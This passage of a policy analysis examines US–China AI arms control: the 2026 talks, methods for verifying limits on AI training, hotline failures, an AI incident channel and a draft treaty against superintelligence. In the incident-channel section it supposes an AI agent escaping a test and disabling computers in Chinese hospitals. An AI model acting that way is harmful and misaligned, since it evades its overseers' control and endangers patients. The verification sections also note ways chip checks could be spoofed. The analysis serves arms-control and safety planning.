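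The sceptics of that period also have a mixed record. Asia Times reports that Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, doubted that Biden and Xi would agree to talks on AI and nuclear arms control. No such talks are known to have begun, although the two leaders made their pledge. The same article cites a prediction that neither side would accept a ban limiting its freedom to use military AI. That has held so far, unless the agreement Bessent described turns out to be as broad as he first said. Another researcher, Guangyu Qiao-Franco, told the South China Morning Post she was "not optimistic" because the United States wanted to limit China's technology and China wanted to become independent. The chip rule supports her reasoning, but the two governments have still reached modest agreements.

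Chinese analysts predicted the 2026 talks fairly well. Before Trump went to Beijing in May, they told the South China Morning Post that the leaders would probably discuss communication channels for military AI risks and might add detail to the 2024 nuclear pledge. The September summit produced an incident channel and a promise of a military crisis memorandum, though neither is specifically about military AI. The two governments have not announced any further detail on the nuclear pledge.

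None of these forecasters gave a probability, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. A better forecast could use the commitment Bessent described and give the probability that both governments will have published the same sentence requiring human involvement in military decisions by the end of 2027. Forecasters who think this promise requires little of either government should expect that they probably will. Those who think China mainly wants to be treated as America's equal should also expect it to sign with Washington what it refused to sign in Seoul and A Coruña, while those who think China avoids military texts should expect it to refuse again.

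## What the findings imply for verification and confidence building

No government has yet asked to inspect another's data centres, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would do there. Someone drafting an agreement can ask of each proposal whether a state would object because of its strategic culture or its interests, and whether a different design would help. If one design would answer both objections, the drafter doesn't need to know which is the real one.

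### How the checks would work

To check a limit on AI training, inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared data centres as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which leaves small users alone. It assumes that a government that cheats will work hard to hide the violation.

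Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, and spies may learn what goes on inside, without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that looking for secret data centres is enough, because a developer can split a training run among many smaller sites. They would rather keep track of the chips, which come from very few factories.

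A chip register would list every advanced chip and its location. Inspectors could start one immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leaves. Beijing would probably want an amnesty for the smuggled American chips on its list, so Washington would have to overlook breaches of its own export law.

A trusted server could check a future chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of it. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in its place, so the chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

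Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares how it used them all, but inspectors can confirm only 6.9 million. On Nvidia H100s, the other 300,000 hours would be enough for roughly 4 × 10²³ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This site could not have broken that limit alone, but three such sites could have done so together, so inspectors have to add up the unconfirmed hours across the whole country.

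Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors continue training from one copy with the declared code and data, and check whether they get the next copy. They need a computing cluster that both governments trust not to leak the model. Sensors on the power supply could help by showing how heavily the chips were used.

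Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot only has to send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside can serve customers, but is of little use in a large training run.

Inspectors can also interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. Neither requires new technology. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

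| Check | Usable now? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and espionage | Yes | Whatever it can find |
| Counting chips, with cameras | Yes, if the host admits inspectors | How many chips the country has, and of what kind |
| Chips that report their location | Not securely | Roughly where each chip is |
| Repeating part of a training run | No, because no trusted cluster exists | Code and data, if the cluster leaks |
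| Sealed devices on network cables | Not securely | Very little, if the device works as intended |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Anything the staff know |

The verification methods that work now tend to reveal the most, and those that reveal less need more research. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they describe are years away, but that developers could design and test one kind of secure device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Until they do, the trade-off between transparency and security will be at its worst.

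### What China is willing to show

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office writes that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It adds that no measure for reducing nuclear risks suits every state, because their forces and circumstances differ too much. Both statements are about nuclear weapons. In the passage on military AI, the office calls for human control and an international framework but proposes no verification.

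Beijing may well apply the same reasoning to AI. It would then promise that humans will control its weapons but decline to show anyone the software. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compares the white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and finds that the main principles have hardly changed. Mokry expects China to keep combining limited transparency with strict secrecy about its capabilities, and to avoid constraints that bind both sides equally. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, is slightly more hopeful because the reference to a "new era" may mean that China feels secure enough to take more voluntary steps.

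The white paper also contains evidence that China will tolerate foreign inspectors. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The white paper says no other member has received more inspections. China also supports a binding protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons, although this support has required little of China since the United States rejected such a protocol in 2001.

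China therefore accepts foreign inspectors with a legal right of entry in its chemical plants. The obvious difference between a chemical plant and a missile base is what an inspector could learn there, so China is more likely to resist inspections because of what they would expose than because of the memory of the unequal treaties. When negotiating with Beijing, drafters can also cite the chemical plant inspections as a precedent for international inspectors visiting civilian sites under rules that apply to everyone.

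### American secrets

*Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes the Treasury secretary's wish for a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. A Chinese negotiator could recall that in 1987 Washington asked for inspections "anywhere, anytime" and withdrew the demand once Moscow seemed ready to accept. American officials haven't had to say what they would let Chinese inspectors see in an AI laboratory, because nobody has proposed such inspections.

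The main objection to inspections will likely be that an inspector could steal a trained model by copying a file, whereas a missile inspector can't take the missile. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how governments have come to treat disclosing a model's design, data or parameters as a security risk. Companies also cite safety when they withhold this information, although secrecy protects their profits too.

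Verification would also raise objections over sovereignty. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that the dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance. The constitutional limit on searches would also apply to data centres, as it did to missile factories. A discreet device would protect the trade secrets but wouldn't satisfy an official who rejects any foreign authority over American companies. That official might find inspections easier to accept if inspectors could only report to the two governments and couldn't give companies orders.

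### Checks that reveal only compliance

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that inspectors told them apart without seeing inside the missile, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

A sealed device on a data centre's network cables could do the same for AI. It would compare the traffic between chips with the work the operator had declared and report only whether the two matched. Each government would help design the device and take samples apart to look for hidden functions. Officials who are secretive by habit could accept it more easily because no foreigner would watch the work and no details would leave the building, and those with a rational fear of exposure could accept it because the rival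 would learn nothing useful for an attack or a negotiation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the device would make cheating easier to detect without requiring more transparency than a state can safely allow.

The device would cover only the chips it is attached to. To show that there are no others, China would still need a register that revealed its shortage of chips. A government could reveal less by handing over the register in encrypted form and unlocking only the entries for sites that inspectors picked at random. But inspectors who picked enough sites could still estimate the total number of chips.

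Each side would also have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials may suspect that American chips contain hidden functions, and American officials would suspect a device that had passed through a Chinese factory. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip checks and recommend open designs that anyone can examine.

An AI model has nothing like a neutron signature that shows whether it is dangerous. Even if inspectors confirmed that a company had stayed under a limit on computing power, its model might still be able to do what the limit was meant to prevent.

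### Why hotlines go unanswered

Confidence-building measures look easier because they don't limit anything. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes what happened in most of the crises below, and Fortune (2023) reports the 2009 crisis.

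| Year | Crisis | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The Foreign Ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The telephone rings unanswered, and the militaries talk about 24 hours later |
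| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the US defence secretary cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the call |

As far as anyone knows, the equipment worked on most of these occasions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans had to wait for messages to be decoded and translated, and they learned that a fast line prevents escalation. Freeman and McFarland find, however, that Chinese strategists often regard a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. These strategists compare hotlines to seatbelts for speeding drivers, reasoning that if a telephone call can keep an incident near the Chinese coast from escalating,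 the Americans will sail there more often.

That comparison could come from an inherited outlook, but a weaker military might also arrive at it through its own reasoning. Hu Bo of Peking University points to the imbalance of power. The obstacle is also organisational, because Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to answer calls and could be accused of being under foreign influence if they did, so calls go unanswered until the leaders have decided what to say.

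China had the same strategic culture and the same telephone link with the United States in 2020 and 2023. In 2020 it feared an attack and wanted to know what the Americans intended, but in 2023 the Americans were the ones who wanted to talk. This difference is the best clue that a channel needs a subject on which the side receiving the call wants information, and someone there with permission to answer.

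Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, suggests sending text and letting the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to anything. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, which gave both sides time to read and think.

### An incident channel under both theories

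Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts disabling computers in Chinese hospitals. The company knows within an hour that it was an accident. Chinese engineers can see only an attack from American servers, and their government has to decide whether to retaliate.

The channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is meant for such cases, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Elmgren and Koh propose a fuller design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would put the channel in civilian agencies, because military channels are disrupted sooner by political disputes. The State Department would run the American side with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and China's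 Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

| | If inherited beliefs are the obstacle | If exposure is the obstacle | A design for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may call | Officials won't speak to foreigners before their leaders decide | Military officers know too many secrets | Civilian duty officers with standing permission to send and acknowledge messages |
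| What triggers a call | A list written in Washington looks like an American rule | Each government leaves out incidents that reveal a weakness | A list written jointly and limited to harm that may cross a border |
| What the caller discloses | Admitting fault costs status | Technical details help the rival to find flaws | The time, the systems affected and how to stop the damage, without blame or code |
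| What shows that it is failing | Silence after an unrelated quarrel | Silence about embarrassing incidents | Unanswered test messages, and incidents that come out in the press first |

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property, requiring an urgent, large-scale response. The hospital case qualifies, but a model that slowly becomes less reliable doesn't. They would handle attacks by the other government through other channels and make all reporting voluntary. Voluntary reporting is easier for both governments to accept, but it also makes withholding a report easier.

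The two theories predict different failures, so the channel's record would help distinguish them. If Washington sold arms to Taiwan in March and Chinese officers stopped answering even routine test messages in April, that would fit the belief that political trust must come before technical cooperation. If they answered every test but never mentioned an incident involving Chinese military software, fear of exposure would be the better explanation. A lack of calls would prove nothing by itself, since there may have been no incidents. Officials should compare the calls with incidents that later became public. If ten serious incidents came to light in a year and only two had gone through the channel, the channel would be failing even if both sides answered the tests promptly.

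Some failures would have nothing to do with either theory. In the hospital case, the company finds out before the government does, and neither country has a well-developed system for making companies report incidents. If the company doesn't tell the US government, the American officer can't warn Beijing.

The hotline record gives some grounds for optimism. A warning about a runaway model would give China information it wants, as Milley's call did in 2020. It also wouldn't make American patrols safer, so the complaint about seatbelts hardly applies. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the American proposal left out chip export controls. This omission made the proposal easier for Washington to offer, but it meant Beijing got no concession for taking part.

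### Definitions, advance notice and expert talks

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren want regular meetings as well as a line for emergencies. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. At the meetings, the two sides would agree on definitions, exchange information, settle how to report incidents, and review incidents afterwards.

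The obstacle to shared definitions is more cultural than material, because a definition exposes no secrets. In September the two governments couldn't agree on whether they were talking about "AI" or "super intelligence". There is a precedent for agreeing on terms, since China led work on two editions of a nuclear glossary with the other four recognised nuclear powers. Listing both names in a glossary is possible, but that can't settle a dispute about substance, such as what counts as an incident. If Chinese officials wanted to include political content written by an American chatbot, Washington would refuse. Limiting "incident" to physical harm and damage to computer systems would avoid that argument.

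Advance notice works for missile launches. China has a notification agreement with Russia, and it told several countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Such notice reveals little, since other countries would detect the launch anyway. Notice of a large training run would reveal much more, because a rival might not otherwise know about the run. Washington would learn how many chips a Chinese company could assemble, and Chinese companies would learn when to expect a new American model. The American and Chinese governments could start by giving a few days' notice of events that become visible anyway, such as the release of a powerful open-weight model.

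In November Bessent described a related exchange of practices for testing models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it involves no commitment to slow down. Testing methods are a sensible subject because each side can learn from the other without seeing its models. Sharing them still carries some risk, since a list of tests shows which dangers a government has thought of.

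Unofficial experts can often keep talking when officials can't. In 2020 they helped pass China's fears to the Pentagon before Milley called. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China shortly before the May summit and discussing the danger that people lose control of AI. Their talks required neither government to disclose or concede anything. But unofficial experts can't commit their governments. Freeman and McFarland also warn that the United States has weakened or closed some of the publicly funded institutes that used to organise such meetings.

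### Stereotypes and mirror images

American officials assumed that Beijing would treat a hotline call as Moscow had, and they found out in a crisis that it didn't. A stereotype about China would have served them better there. But an official who relies on the stereotype that China never admits inspectors will not ask for any, and so will not learn that it has admitted them to chemical plants hundreds of times.

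Wrong predictions of refusal are harder to notice than wrong predictions of cooperation. A government that expects refusal never makes the offer, so nothing corrects its mistake, whereas one that expects cooperation finds out when its calls go unanswered. This is a reason to make more offers than a forecast based on strategic culture would justify, and not to rely on an agreement in an emergency until both sides have used it in calmer times.

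Chinese observers can misread Americans in the same way. Commentators in Asia Times attributed Washington's offer of AI talks to fear of losing its lead. A Chinese official who agreed with them might hold out for larger concessions, although worry about the technology itself could have produced the same offer.

The drafter can guard against both errors by offering several versions at once. For example, Beijing could choose between international inspectors with a narrow list of things to inspect and sealed devices with no inspectors. Its choice would be better evidence of its real objection than a speech, and nobody would have to accuse it of objecting.

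### Mediation by other states

Tran argues that South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology and ties to both the United States and China, could certify what the two powers can't verify about each other. If Singapore did the certifying, for example, China might avoid the indignity of American inspectors, and the United States might not have to rely on a UN body in which it could be outvoted.

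Changing the inspector's nationality removes only the cultural obstacle. A Singaporean who counts Chinese chips learns the same number as an American and may pass it on, willingly or not. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives China good reason to worry about this. Mediators would be more useful running the trusted cluster used to repeat training runs. But that cluster would hold parts of the world's most valuable models, which would make it a target for intelligence services.

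Each of the three countries also has its own difficulty. South Korea is an American ally, and China declined to sign either of the AI texts from summits held there. India has a disputed border with China. Singapore has good relations with both powers, but in November Washington restricted chip exports to it and other countries. Tran's study shows that such countries benefit from delay and from keeping their options open, so they may be in less of a hurry than the powers they serve.

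### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the most ambitious proposal, a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe to do so. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make up for less computing power. A council led by the United States and China would run the system.

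The limit is severe. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, which would make the fear of exposure strongest. Later the treaty would rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips, which would ease that fear if they worked.

Equal leadership of the council should suit Beijing but would suit Moscow much less, because the strategic-culture account predicts that Russia will reject rules that others wrote. Russia could hardly train a frontier model, but the draft allows members to disrupt forbidden projects, and nobody would want to do that to a state with thousands of nuclear weapons. Russia would be easy to include, since the draft lets the council add members.

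The American lead is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give it up and that the political will doesn't exist today. Sedensky reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because China would catch up. Better devices or different inspectors can't remove that objection, but a frightening accident might. Baker and colleagues compare the effect of such an event to that of the Cuban missile crisis. Even after one, governments might want proof that their rivals were complying, which is a reason to develop the devices before anyone agrees to use them.

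A treaty also needs terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed comparable arms and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. It recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

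A short notice period makes it easier for a government to join, because it can leave if an outsider starts to catch up. But it does little to reassure a partner that has watched American policy change with each president. A president who gave notice on taking office in January would be out of the treaty in May. The treaty could require the monitoring devices to keep running for a year after a member leaves. The departing government might switch them off anyway, but its rival would then know that something had changed.
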